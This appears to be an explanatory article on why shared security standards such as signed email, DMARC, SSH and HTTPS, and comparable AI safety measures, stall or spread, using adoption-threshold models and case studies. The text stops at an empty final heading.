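# How AI safety standards and shared verification systems gain their first adopters

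## What is safety infrastructure that pays off only when many use it?

Safety infrastructure is the set of shared systems that people and organisations use to check one another, such as protocols that prove who sent a message, public logs, common documentation, labels that record where an image came from, and outside tests of AI models. Much of it gives the first adopter little benefit but becomes very useful to everyone once most organisations have adopted it. Internet engineers have struggled with this since the 1990s, because they had to add security to a network that was already running without it. AI developers are now in a similar position. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare the internet's protocols with the new ones that connect AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) to those tools. They warn that a secure protocol can be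 affordable to install and still spread slowly, because each adopter gains almost nothing until the others adopt it too.

### Signed messages

Email is the easiest example to follow. Its protocol dates from 1982 and has no way to verify senders, so anyone can put any address in the "From" line. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, sent themselves a message that appeared to come from the US immigration service, and it reached their Yahoo inbox with no warning.

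A standard called DKIM can help here by using digital signatures. The sender's mail server signs each outgoing message with a secret key. The matching public key is listed in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names such as example.com. The receiving server fetches the public key to confirm that the message came from the sender's domain and that nobody altered it on the way.

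A digital signature on an email is useless until recipients check it, and checking is close to useless until senders sign. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) explains why with an example. Bob, who checks signatures, receives an unsigned message that seems to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob can't tell which is the case. He could phone Alice to ask, but he can't phone everyone who writes to him. If he accepts unsigned mail, a forger only has to leave the signature off, but if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted signing, which early on is nearly everyone.

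Signed email therefore has a network effect, meaning that its value to each user rises as more people use it. Once enough people sign, Bob gains more than he loses by rejecting unsigned mail. The adoption threshold, which engineers also call the tipping point or critical mass, is the share of adopters above which the next organisation gains more than it loses by joining without outside help. First adopters are those who join below this threshold, when the burden of joining still outweighs the direct benefit.

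A gatekeeper, meaning a party such as a browser maker or hosting platform that others must satisfy to reach users, can make a standard worth adopting even when few others have adopted it. Google is one for email. Its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, because attackers hide among legitimate senders with badly configured systems. Those senders have had to authenticate their mail since February 2024, and Gmail has been rejecting more noncompliant mail since November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A shop that wants its newsletter to reach Gmail users now has a reason to authenticate it regardless of how many other shops do.

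### Why organisations wait

Suppose a hundred firms could each install a shared check for $10,000, and each firm that installed it would gain $200 for every other firm that did too. If all hundred install it, each gains $19,800, or $9,800 after the cost of installation. The first firm to install it spends $10,000 and gains nothing until others follow. Installing it is profitable only if more than fifty other firms do the same. Each firm therefore does better to let the others go first, and if they all wait, nobody installs the check, even though every firm would be better off if they all did.

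Real adopters differ in their costs and benefits, and formal models of adoption allow for that, but the same logic applies. Ozment and Schechter assume that users can adopt as soon as it suits them and face no penalty for adopting late. They add that costs may even fall as others deploy, which gives users another reason to wait. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a study for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) note that the first deployers lose their investment if nobody follows them.

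Hu and colleagues heard this reasoning from people who run mail servers. They wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine agreed to answer. One said that too few others had adopted the protocols to make it worth the trouble. Another said of SPF, a public list of the servers that may send a domain's mail, "If I am an email provider, I am not motivated to set up SPF". This administrator wanted everyone else to set it up so that the provider could check incoming mail. Nine volunteers are a small sample, but their servers' settings were consistent with their answers. Of the eight services the researchers could measure, seven ran all three of the main checks on incoming mail, but only three published both of the public records that help other services check their outgoing mail.

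The blunter administrator may never gain enough to justify publishing the list, however many others join, because doing so mainly protects other providers' customers. Ozment and Schechter call such adopters "losers" because general adoption leaves them worse off even though it benefits the group as a whole. Somebody must either compensate them or compel them to adopt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds the same split in proposals for controlling what AI agents may do. The tools' operators would have to build the checks, while parties further up the line would benefit from being able to hold someone accountable.

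Companies may also hesitate to switch first because, if the change breaks something for a few customers, they may lose those customers to a rival that hasn't switched. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes how the Internet Society, a non-profit, dealt with this fear when it promoted IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It persuaded competing companies to turn IPv6 on during the same day, so that none of them took the risk alone. Some found no problems and left it on.

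Delay also makes security harder to add, because the insecure version keeps spreading. The Model Context Protocol, a common format through which AI agents call outside tools, was released in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers for it by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Anyone who adds security later must keep existing connections working and persuade people to pay more for a secure version of something they already have.

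### Four structures

How bad the waiting problem gets depends on who has to act before anyone benefits.

Some tools protect an adopter even if nobody else uses them. Thaler and Aboba call a protocol "incrementally deployable" if early adopters benefit even though the rest of the internet does not support it. Their standard example is network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address. A household or company can install it without asking anybody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an AI company that puts an oversight layer on its own agents is in much the same position. These tools can still be expensive or annoying, but they don't need a minimum number of users to be useful.

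Two-sided tools need both a producer and a checker. Signed email is one example. Another is a credential that an AI agent presents to a website, which is useless if the website doesn't read it. If half of all email senders sign and half of all recipients check, independently of each other, signatures protect only a quarter of messages.

Some systems form a chain that fails if any link is missing. One example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names. A signature at the root of the directory authenticates the key for .com, a signature at .com authenticates the key for example.com, and a computer can verify an address only if every level above it has signed. A label on an AI-generated image also depends on a chain if each platform that passes the image along has to preserve the label. If a chain has five links, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of adoption,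 it will be complete only about a third of the time.

High adoption by one necessary party can also hide the lack of adoption by another. Thaler describes Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal that a line is overloaded without waiting for data to be lost. It works only if both computers and the equipment between them support it. Engineers standardised it in 2001, but some home routers crashed when they encountered it, firewalls began stripping out the signal, and deployment failed. Later, Linux and Windows servers started to accept it whenever the other side requested it, which carried almost no risk, and support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 per cent in late 2014. In 2017 engineers still hoped this would give operators of the equipment in between a reason to send the signal at all.

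Joint restraint is the hardest of these structures because it puts its adopters at a disadvantage if rivals do not join. For example, an AI laboratory might let outsiders try to refute its safety claims while its competitors do not. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the result a first-mover disadvantage, because the laboratory bears the overhead in a market where speed brings funding, staff and customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on governments, which may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own AI industry if they think other countries are not taking comparable ones.

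Passing a threshold of adopters may not be enough to make a costly AI safeguard spread. Someone who doesn't sign email merely fails to help, and has more reason to start as others do. But a laboratory that skips a costly safeguard can take business from those that keep it, and its advantage may be largest when all the others keep it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that publication venues and research funders require or pay for verification, but concedes that this would not remove the disadvantage for a laboratory competing purely on capability.

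### SSH, which hardly had to wait

In 1995 someone stole passwords from a university's network by listening to its traffic. Tatu Ylönen, who was at the university, responded by writing SSH (secure shell), a program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The tools it replaced, such as telnet, sent passwords in readable form. Ylönen released SSH in July 1995. It had around 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000, according to *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003).

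SSH works only if both the user's machine and the server run it. But most people had login accounts on only a few computers, and many had just one, so they only needed those servers to run SSH. The organisation that ran the servers could usually tell its users what to install, so it could switch both sides together and get nearly the full benefit at once. Web browsers, by contrast, connect to countless servers belonging to strangers, which is one reason HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, had a slower start.

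Internal adoption also solved Bob's problem. Administrators could tell their users which machines had switched, and the SSH program remembered which servers had identified themselves before. The first time it connected to a server, it accepted the server's identity without verifying it. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", according to Thaler and Aboba, but users liked it, and organisations didn't have to set up a central system for distributing keys.

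SSH was also easy to adopt. It offered much the same commands and functions as the old tools, and free versions became available. It could also automatically show a program running on a remote machine on the user's own screen, a convenience unrelated to security. Administrators had their own reason to switch, because an intruder with one stolen password could often take over the entire machine.

Rosasco and Larochelle compare SSH with the secure replacements for FTP, the standard way of transferring files, which had made little headway by 2003. Those replacements came in several incompatible versions, offered few programs to choose from, and added no attractive feature. A stolen FTP password also tended to hurt only its owner. The comparison is useful, but the cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference was decisive. File transfer to a known account presumably faced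 weak network effects too. If so, escaping the waiting problem was not enough by itself, and SSH's low cost and extra convenience contributed a good deal to its adoption.

Ozment and Schechter conclude from cases like this that designers should build in features that are useful within a single organisation. Fax machines spread this way, with companies first buying them to connect their own offices.

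### What counts as adoption

"Widely adopted" can mean that a safety tool is widely available, that many organisations use it, or that many use it well enough to protect anyone. These levels of adoption often differ greatly.

Email encryption shows how far use can lag behind availability. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) examined 27 years of mail from 37,089 users at a large university. The two main tools for signing and encrypting messages had been around for decades, yet only 5.46 per cent of the users ever tried either. They signed 2.8 per cent of messages and encrypted 0.06 per cent. Even when users of the more popular tool had already exchanged the necessary certificates, so that both sides could encrypt, they encrypted on average just 3.36 per cent of the mail between them. Handling the keys was too much trouble, especially for people who read their mail in several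 programs.

Domain owners can also adopt a safeguard without gaining much protection from it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) examined 12 million domains and found that 56.5 per cent had published an SPF record, which lists the permitted senders of a domain's email. But 34.7 per cent of the domains permitted more than 100,000 internet addresses, which makes it much easier for a forger to send from a permitted address.

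The record called DMARC has a similar weakness. A domain's owner uses it to tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail authentication: nothing ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). With "reject", Bob knows to refuse unauthenticated messages from Alice's domain, but "none" leaves him as unsure about them as he was without the record. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 measurements in which about half of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record and fewer than 20 per cent used "quarantine" or "reject". Berezin calls this pattern "compliance as a formality" in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. Another name for it is nominal adoption, which means meeting a standard in form without the quality or use that would make it protective.

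Gmail's rules help explain the pattern because a policy of "none" satisfies them. Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none" and collecting reports, so that the owner can find mistakes before legitimate mail begins to bounce. But many owners stop there. A 2017 US government directive, by contrast, required federal agencies to move on to "reject", so an agency that stopped at "none" had not complied. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within eighteen months. The rule's wording can't account for the whole rise, since agencies have to follow orders and most email senders do not.

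Even diligent use of a safety tool fails if the tool itself is flawed. WEP, the original encryption for wireless networks, spread widely because any network's owner could turn it on and benefit without waiting for others. But its designers had misused the cipher it relied on, so its security was flawed however carefully people set it up. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there is little evidence of how well those measures work over the long term.

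## How many adopters are needed before others follow unprompted?

Each of the hundred identical firms in the earlier example benefited from joining only if more than fifty others joined. That threshold followed from the cost and benefit chosen for the example. Ozment and Schechter give a more general way to find the threshold, starting from each user's adoption cost and the benefit each user gets from any given set of fellow adopters.

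### Costs, benefits and the order of joining

Let A be the set of users who have adopted a tool. Each user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ to join and receives a benefit bᵢ(A) that depends on who else is in A. The benefit never falls as A grows.

Adoption can spread without outside help only if users can join in some order in which each gains as soon as they join. If users are numbered in that order, this means bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ for every user i, where Aᵢ is the set of the first i users. If nobody gains from joining first, no such order exists.

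A group can also benefit as a whole while one of its members loses. Suppose three companies would each pay 3 to adopt a tool. If all three adopt it, two gain 5 each and the third gains 1, for a total benefit of 11 and a total cost of 9. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, the first two are winners, because their benefit at least covers their cost, and the third is a loser. Suppose also that the first two would gain only 2 each without the third. They then come out ahead only if the third company adopts at a loss. If the winners each paid it 1.2, all three would come out ahead.

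Three companies could probably agree that those who gain from adoption will compensate those who lose. Ozment and Schechter point out that in a large network, the net gain is usually spread over so many users that such payments are hard to arrange. A government could order the losers to adopt, but it would have to cover their costs or face their resistance.

### Two benefit curves

To calculate the threshold, Ozment and Schechter assume that every user gets the same benefit and that this benefit depends only on the share of users who have adopted, x. The threshold is the share at which the benefit, B(x), equals the cost.

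The simplest curve is a straight line. It comes from Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value to each user is proportional to the number of other people that user can reach. With N potential users and a maximum benefit of M, the formula is B(x) = K(x − 1/N), where K = MN/(N − 1). In a large network, this is approximately B(x) = Mx.

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argued that Metcalfe's law greatly overestimates the value of large networks because most people care about some contacts much more than others. Slides from the University of Minnesota (2005) connect their alternative to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second most valuable item is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum of these values grows like a logarithm, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Ozment and Schechter write the resulting benefit as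 B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where x is the fraction of people who have adopted, ln is the natural logarithm and Q = e^M − 1. The benefit is zero when nobody has adopted and M when everyone has.

With M = 3, Q is about 19.1. For a cost of 1, the threshold x satisfies 1 + 19.1x = e (about 2.72), so x is about 9 per cent. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

| | Threshold on the logarithmic curve | Threshold on the straight line |
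|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Cost of 1 | 9% | 33% |
| Cost of 1, with a private benefit of 0.5 | 3% | 17% |

The private benefit in the last row is one an adopter gets whatever others do, such as a useful feature bundled with the tool. All these numbers are illustrative, and 9 per cent is not a forecast for any real standard, but they show how much the threshold depends on the shape of the curve. On the logarithmic curve, the first 9 per cent of users bring a third of the maximum benefit, while the final 67 per cent bring the last third. Halving the cost from 2 to 1 therefore cuts the threshold by almost three quarters, compared with a half on the straight line.

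Which curve fits better is still disputed. The essay *Metcalfe's Law* calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments poor and points to Facebook and Tencent, whose value has grown much as Metcalfe guessed. But a social media company's value is weak evidence of how much one mail server gains when another starts signing. Anyone planning a new standard without better data should probably calculate both thresholds and prepare for the higher one.

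Falling just short of the threshold can waste the whole effort. In *Overcoming the Challenges of Network Technology Adoption*, Guérin describes the threshold as an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones, at zero and full adoption. Suppose that, on the logarithmic curve, a tool has a cost of 2 and a campaign ends when 30 per cent of users have adopted it. Each adopter gets a benefit of only 1.9, so nobody new has a reason to join, and adopters who can save the cost by dropping out have a reason to leave.

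### Why authentication has a higher threshold

Bob cannot tell whether an unsigned message from Alice is a forgery. But if he rejects unsigned mail, he loses touch with everyone who has not adopted signing, and these thresholds don't account for that loss.

This loss is greatest when almost nobody signs and disappears once everyone does. Suppose Bob loses 2(1 − x), on top of the ordinary cost of 1. The threshold then rises from 9 to about 41 per cent on the logarithmic curve, and from 33 to 60 per cent on the straight line. At the old threshold of 9 per cent, Bob would gain 1 from authentication at a total cost of 2.8.

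Bob could avoid most of this loss if he had a secure way to find out which domains sign their mail. Ozment and Schechter proposed that each domain announce this in the internet's directory of names, and sign the entry so that an attacker could not alter or hide it. DMARC records now partly serve this purpose for domains with a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". If DMARC worked perfectly, Bob could reject failed messages from those domains and still accept unsigned mail from everyone else, so his threshold would fall back to 9 per cent.

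But some genuine mail fails the checks too. Forwarding and mailing lists are common causes, according to the email company EmailLabs. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, therefore lets receivers ignore a domain's request. EmailLabs quotes a rule in the standard against rejecting a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". If such exceptions left Bob with half of the original loss, his threshold would be about 25 per cent.

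Many domains also give Bob no clear instructions for handling messages that fail DMARC checks. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports an August 2026 scan of popular domains by his company, Palisade. It found that 58.1 per cent of them had DMARC records, and 64 per cent of those records had a policy of quarantining or rejecting failures. Bob therefore gets clear instructions from about 37 per cent of the domains. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found a share of 22.9 per cent in a broader group of 1.8 million domains.

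### How one missing firm can stop the rest

The thresholds so far assume identical users. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter instead gave each person a separate threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He mostly used riots as his example, but he meant the model to cover the spread of innovations too.

If five firms need 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 prior adopters, all five will adopt. The firm that needs none goes first, which is enough for the firm that needs one, and so on. Without the firm that needs one, adoption stops after the first firm, because the next in line needs two prior adopters and sees only one. If the firm that needs four were missing instead, the other four would still adopt.

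In Granovetter's example, each of a hundred people has a different threshold from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. All of them end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. For the same reason, a stalled safety standard is poor evidence that firms do not want it.

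Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, the share at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people join when the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone joins when it is just over 12.2, even though the average threshold is the same.

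Luck can also decide the outcome. Granovetter imagined a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common and drew crowds of a hundred from it at random. About half of the crowds would produce one rioter or none. Similarly, in a small industry of five firms, if each has an equal chance of needing 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 prior adopters, about a third of the time none is willing to go first.

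### Six ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter list six interventions, each of which changes a particular term in the model. The last column of the table applies them to the tool with a cost of 2 and a threshold of 33 per cent on the logarithmic curve.

| Intervention | What it changes | What the example requires or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Raises everyone's benefit, because adopters avoid a penalty | A penalty above 2 makes even the first user adopt |
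| Partial mandate | Raises the benefit for some users in the same way | The mandate must cover about 33% of users |
| Bundling | Adds a benefit that does not depend on other adopters | A private benefit of 1 lowers the threshold to 9% |
| Adoption inside one large organisation | Raises x through a single decision | The organisation must contain about 33% of users |
| Coordination | Raises x through a joint decision | The coalition must contain about 33% of users |
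| Subsidy | Lowers the cost | A subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold to 9% |

A global mandate makes the threshold irrelevant, but it works only if somebody has power over every user. Ozment and Schechter ruled out such a mandate for the internet because no government has that power.

Partial mandates are more practical, though they can easily cover too few users. If one covered only 20 per cent of users in the example, each of them would pay 2 for a benefit of about 1.6, and nobody else would follow. Something similar happened with email. Adherence to the 2017 US directive on DMARC reached over 99 per cent in the federal civilian branch, according to *The Coverage Gap*, which calls a binding mandate on a defined group the strongest observed predictor of rapid adoption. But that is adoption within the group, and most other domains did not follow. In 2023, only 29.1 per cent of the 1.8 million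 most popular domains had a valid DMARC record, according to EasyDMARC.

A gatekeeper can impose a partial mandate too. Gmail's requirements apply only to bulk senders, but according to Google, a domain that reaches the limit once counts as a bulk sender permanently, even if it later sends less. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, when the requirements took effect. By early 2026 the share of domains with a valid DMARC record had reached 52.1 per cent in EasyDMARC's data. Email has not necessarily passed its threshold, because nobody can tell whether adoption would continue without Gmail's requirements while they remain in force.

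Bundling and subsidies have the same effect on the arithmetic, since a private benefit of 1 is worth as much to an adopter as a discount of 1. They differ in who pays. The adopter bears any cost of a bundled feature, so the feature helps only if it is worth more than it costs. A sponsor can subsidize individual adopters or pay for free software that lowers the cost for everyone. Guérin calculates that subsidies that are too small or too large waste money.

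Coordination may need far fewer partners than the table suggests if firms differ in how many prior adopters they need. Suppose five firms need 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Without an agreement, only the first will adopt, because none of the others will follow just one adopter. But if the two firms that each need two prior adopters agree to join together, each can count the other and the first firm, and the remaining two then follow. An agreement between two firms is therefore enough to bring in all five. The organiser still has to find those two firms, and may have to draft a contract and make sure that both keep to it.

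### Unequal users, expectations and outsiders

Assuming that all users get the same private benefit from a tool can make its prospects look worse than they are. Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira (2013), in *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, give each user a net gain of V = U + ex − c, where U is the user's private benefit, e is the strength of the network effect, x is the share of users who have adopted and c is the cost. If the cost is 1, the network benefit is 3x and every firm has a private benefit of 0.5, the threshold is 17 per cent. If private benefits instead range evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, with the same average, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. It falls because the firms with the largest private benefits will adopt when few others have, and their adoption increases the network benefit for the rest.

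Differences between users can also make bundling backfire. Suppose half of all firms like one tool and half like another, and each firm gets a private benefit of 1 from every tool it likes. Together the tools cost 1.8 and have a network benefit of 3.2x. How many firms adopt the bundle depends on how far the two groups overlap:

- If no firm likes both tools, each firm has a private benefit of 1, which is less than the cost, and nobody starts. If one of the tools costs only 0.5 by itself, half of the firms would have adopted it on its own.
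- If 30 per cent of firms like both tools, 40 per cent like one and 30 per cent like neither, the first group adopts at once. This gives the others a network benefit of nearly 1, which is enough for the firms that like one tool. Once they have joined, the rest follow.
- If the same half of firms like both tools, that half adopts. The other half would get a network benefit of only 1.6 and stays out.

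Weber and colleagues conclude that a bundle usually needs some overlap between the people who like each of its parts. The usual pricing advice is to bundle products that appeal to different customers, because a company setting a price wants its customers to value the package about equally. A new network instead needs a group keen enough to start.

Who adopts can matter as much as how many do. An email user gains more if their bank signs its email than if a stranger does. Granovetter allowed for this by giving friends' actions more weight than strangers'. In his example, a person who will act once half of a crowd has acted sees that 48 of 100 people have done so. If 15 of the person's 20 friends are among the 48, and friends count double, the weighted share is 52.5 per cent, so the person acts.

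Ozment and Schechter also leave out expectations about what others will do. Users in their model can adopt instantly, so they only need to look at what others have already done. This is realistic if a service provider can switch the tool on for them, but a firm that needs a year to build a safeguard has to guess what its rivals will have done by then.

The problem could be much smaller if firms expect one another to adopt. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, whose work Ozment and Schechter discuss, modelled identical, fully informed firms that anticipate one another's choices. They found that such firms always adopt a superior standard, even if an older one is already widespread. In the hundred-firm example, the last firm would join if the other 99 had. The firm before it can work this out, and so can each earlier firm, so the first adopts because it is confident the others will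 follow. Farrell and Saloner attribute stalling to incomplete information. If they are right, firms that credibly reveal their plans could get a standard started without any change in costs. But real firms are neither identical nor fully informed, and they can easily make a public promise to adopt and then delay.

A more serious problem with the model is that it assumes only adopters gain, when outsiders can benefit too. Gmail users, who did not have to adopt anything themselves, received 75 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after Gmail began to require some form of authentication, according to Google.

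If outsiders get half the benefit that adopters get, joining brings a firm only the other half. With a cost of 1, the threshold on the logarithmic curve rises from 9 to 33 per cent. With a cost of 2, there is no threshold, because even under universal adoption membership would be worth only 1.5 more than staying out. Every firm would still be better off if all of them adopted, since each would gain 3 at a cost of 2. But no firm would join unprompted, however many others had, so any subsidy, penalty or private benefit that makes joining worthwhile has to be permanent.

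### Planning the change

Engineers at the Internet Architecture Board reached a similar view from experience. A change is easiest, Thaler writes in the board's guidance, when the people who bear its costs also get its benefits. Those costs include staff training, new working practices, billing systems and legal work as well as equipment and software. He recommends that a plan for introducing a new protocol contain six things:

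1. A survey of what people already use, including optional features and manufacturers' own variations.
2. An explanation of why each party would take part. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can lead this astray.
3. A series of phases, with a test for moving from one to the next. Dates are hard to predict, so a test such as "use of the old version has fallen below a certain level" is often more useful.
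4. A way to measure progress, for example by scanning servers from outside.
5. A fallback if something goes wrong, such as returning to the old version for a while.
6. A way to reach the people affected and hear their objections, since many of them never read technical standards.

Planners must also decide whether the old and new versions will run side by side. A "flag day", on which everyone switches at once, would solve Bob's problem because every honest sender would have a signature. Regulators could set a date for ending analogue television in the United States, but a flag day is impractical or even impossible when many independent parties are involved. Most internet protocols have to coexist with their predecessors for years, during which attackers can choose the weaker version or force its use by pretending not to understand the stronger one.

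## What took HTTPS from a minority of web traffic to nearly all of it?

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange pages. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the operator of a hotel's wireless network, can read or change a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS prevents both and confirms that the browser has reached the site it requested. It does not protect visitors from flaws in the site itself.

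Browsers and web servers began to support HTTPS in the mid-1990s, so a site that switched could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites to do the same. Most sites stayed with HTTP anyway. According to Ozment and Schechter, credit card companies required merchants to use HTTPS by 2006, yet there were fewer than 300,000 of the digital certificates a site needs for it, compared with 40 million .com domains. The requirement gave shops a reason to encrypt payments, but it didn't apply to blogs or local newspapers, whose owners would have had to pay for protection that mostly benefited visitors.

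### The cost of switching

The certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for a website's identity by signing its certificate. According to *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), a site's owner had to prove control of the domain, install the certificate, configure the server, and get a new certificate whenever the old one expired. Most authorities charged annual fees, which could reach hundreds of dollars. GoDaddy, a large hosting company, charged $60 for a basic certificate and $199 for one with the most thorough identity checks.

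A website that switched to HTTPS also had to load everything on its pages over HTTPS, because browsers may block insecure elements on a secure page. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Washington Post's home page made 262 requests to 41 sources. A publisher like that could not switch safely until its advertisers and other suppliers supported HTTPS. HTTPS therefore had a network effect, though a weaker one than signed email.

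### Five pushes

In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results. This gave site owners a private benefit that, unusually, was largest for the first adopters, which is useful for getting adoption started. A shop that switched early could rise above its rivals, but the advantage would disappear once they had all switched. Google called it only "a very lightweight signal", and nobody seems to know how many sites switched because of it.

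Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), made switching to HTTPS cheaper and easier. It issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on a site owner's server can obtain and renew them automatically. Sponsors paid for this, beginning with Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust.

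Browsers reject certificates from an authority they don't trust, and at first they didn't trust Let's Encrypt. IdenTrust, an established authority, solved this by vouching for Let's Encrypt with its own signature. Let's Encrypt could not have launched its service otherwise, according to ISRG (2025). It had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and 100 million by June 2017.

A hosting company can switch on HTTPS for all its customers, including those who have never heard of it and would not seek out a free certificate. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, report that content delivery networks, which serve copies of websites from computers near the visitors, and large hosts built the automated service into their platforms. Each host did the work once, and its customers often had to do nothing. Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in one day in September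 2018, and ISRG gives much of the credit to Squarespace and Shopify, which run websites and online shops for other people.

Browser makers began to reserve new features for secure pages. From 2016, a site needed HTTPS to ask Chrome, Google's browser, for a visitor's location. Service Workers, which let a page keep working offline, also required it. Browser makers wanted to stop attackers on the network from abusing powerful features, but the restriction also gave developers a selfish reason to switch. Bundling the features with HTTPS took browser makers very little effort, because they only had to withhold the features from pages without HTTPS.

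In the last push, browsers began warning visitors about HTTP pages, so site owners who stayed with HTTP risked looking careless to customers. Chrome used to mark these pages with a neutral symbol, but in September 2016 it announced that it would gradually start to label them as not secure (Chromium Blog, 2016). Studies had found that people don't notice when a "secure" icon is missing, and that they stop seeing warnings that appear too often. Chrome and Firefox therefore began, in early 2017, with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Chrome then added pages on which the visitor typed anything, and all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*. Later it labelled every HTTP page.

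Browser warnings about HTTP pages would not have worked in 2014, when most page loads still used HTTP, because people would have seen them constantly and learned to ignore them. Each site that switched to HTTPS made the warnings rarer, which allowed browser makers to strengthen them and put more pressure on the sites still using HTTP. This network effect was probably more important than the one between publishers and their advertisers.

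### Popular sites and the rest

Popular sites switched first. In February 2017 Felt and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the hundred most popular sites supported HTTPS. The share was 70 per cent among the top thousand, 60 per cent among the top 10,000 and 40 per cent among the top million.

Only 10 per cent of the top million sites used HTTPS by default, meaning they redirected visitors who arrived over HTTP. Another 30 per cent supported HTTPS but did not redirect visitors, so someone who followed an old HTTP link still got an unencrypted page. Much of the later progress came from turning this nominal adoption into real use. Among a hundred leading sites not owned by Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 per cent in one year.

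Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among leading sites to the new features and to public demand after reports of surveillance and tampering. For less popular sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Their judgements are informed by their work on browsers, but they did not test these explanations in the study.

Mirian and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with HTTPS adoption. They scanned the top million sites on 31 August 2017 and found that 60 per cent of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. They also opened accounts with eight of the most popular hosting providers, as an ordinary customer would, and tried to set up a secure site on each. The table gives some of their results for sites outside the top 10,000.

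| Where the site is hosted | Share with HTTPS | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 81% | Nothing, and it was free |
| DigitalOcean | 51% | Obtain and install a certificate on a rented server |
| OVH | 49% | Nothing for a new site, and it was free |
| The owner's own servers | 25% | Everything |
| GoDaddy | 24% | Usually pay a fee or choose a dearer plan |

Price mattered more to small sites. Let's Encrypt had issued 17 per cent of the certificates on less popular sites but only 4 per cent of those on the top 10,000. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29 per cent of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8 per cent of the popular ones.

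A site's age made little difference to whether it had HTTPS. The researchers measured the link using mutual information, which here would be 0 if age and HTTPS were unrelated and 1 if age completely determined whether a site had HTTPS. For less popular sites, it was between 0.001 and 0.18, depending on how they estimated age. The higher values came from samples of only a hundred sites, so chance could have produced much of the apparent link. Many brand-new sites still lacked HTTPS, so the problem would not disappear as old sites closed.

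Server software didn't matter much either, which is more surprising because a free tool could install a Let's Encrypt certificate with a simple command on the two most common kinds of server. Apparently, making HTTPS easy for owners who went looking for it was not enough. Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the twenty largest hosts had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among less popular sites would have reached 69 per cent.

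### How much each push contributed

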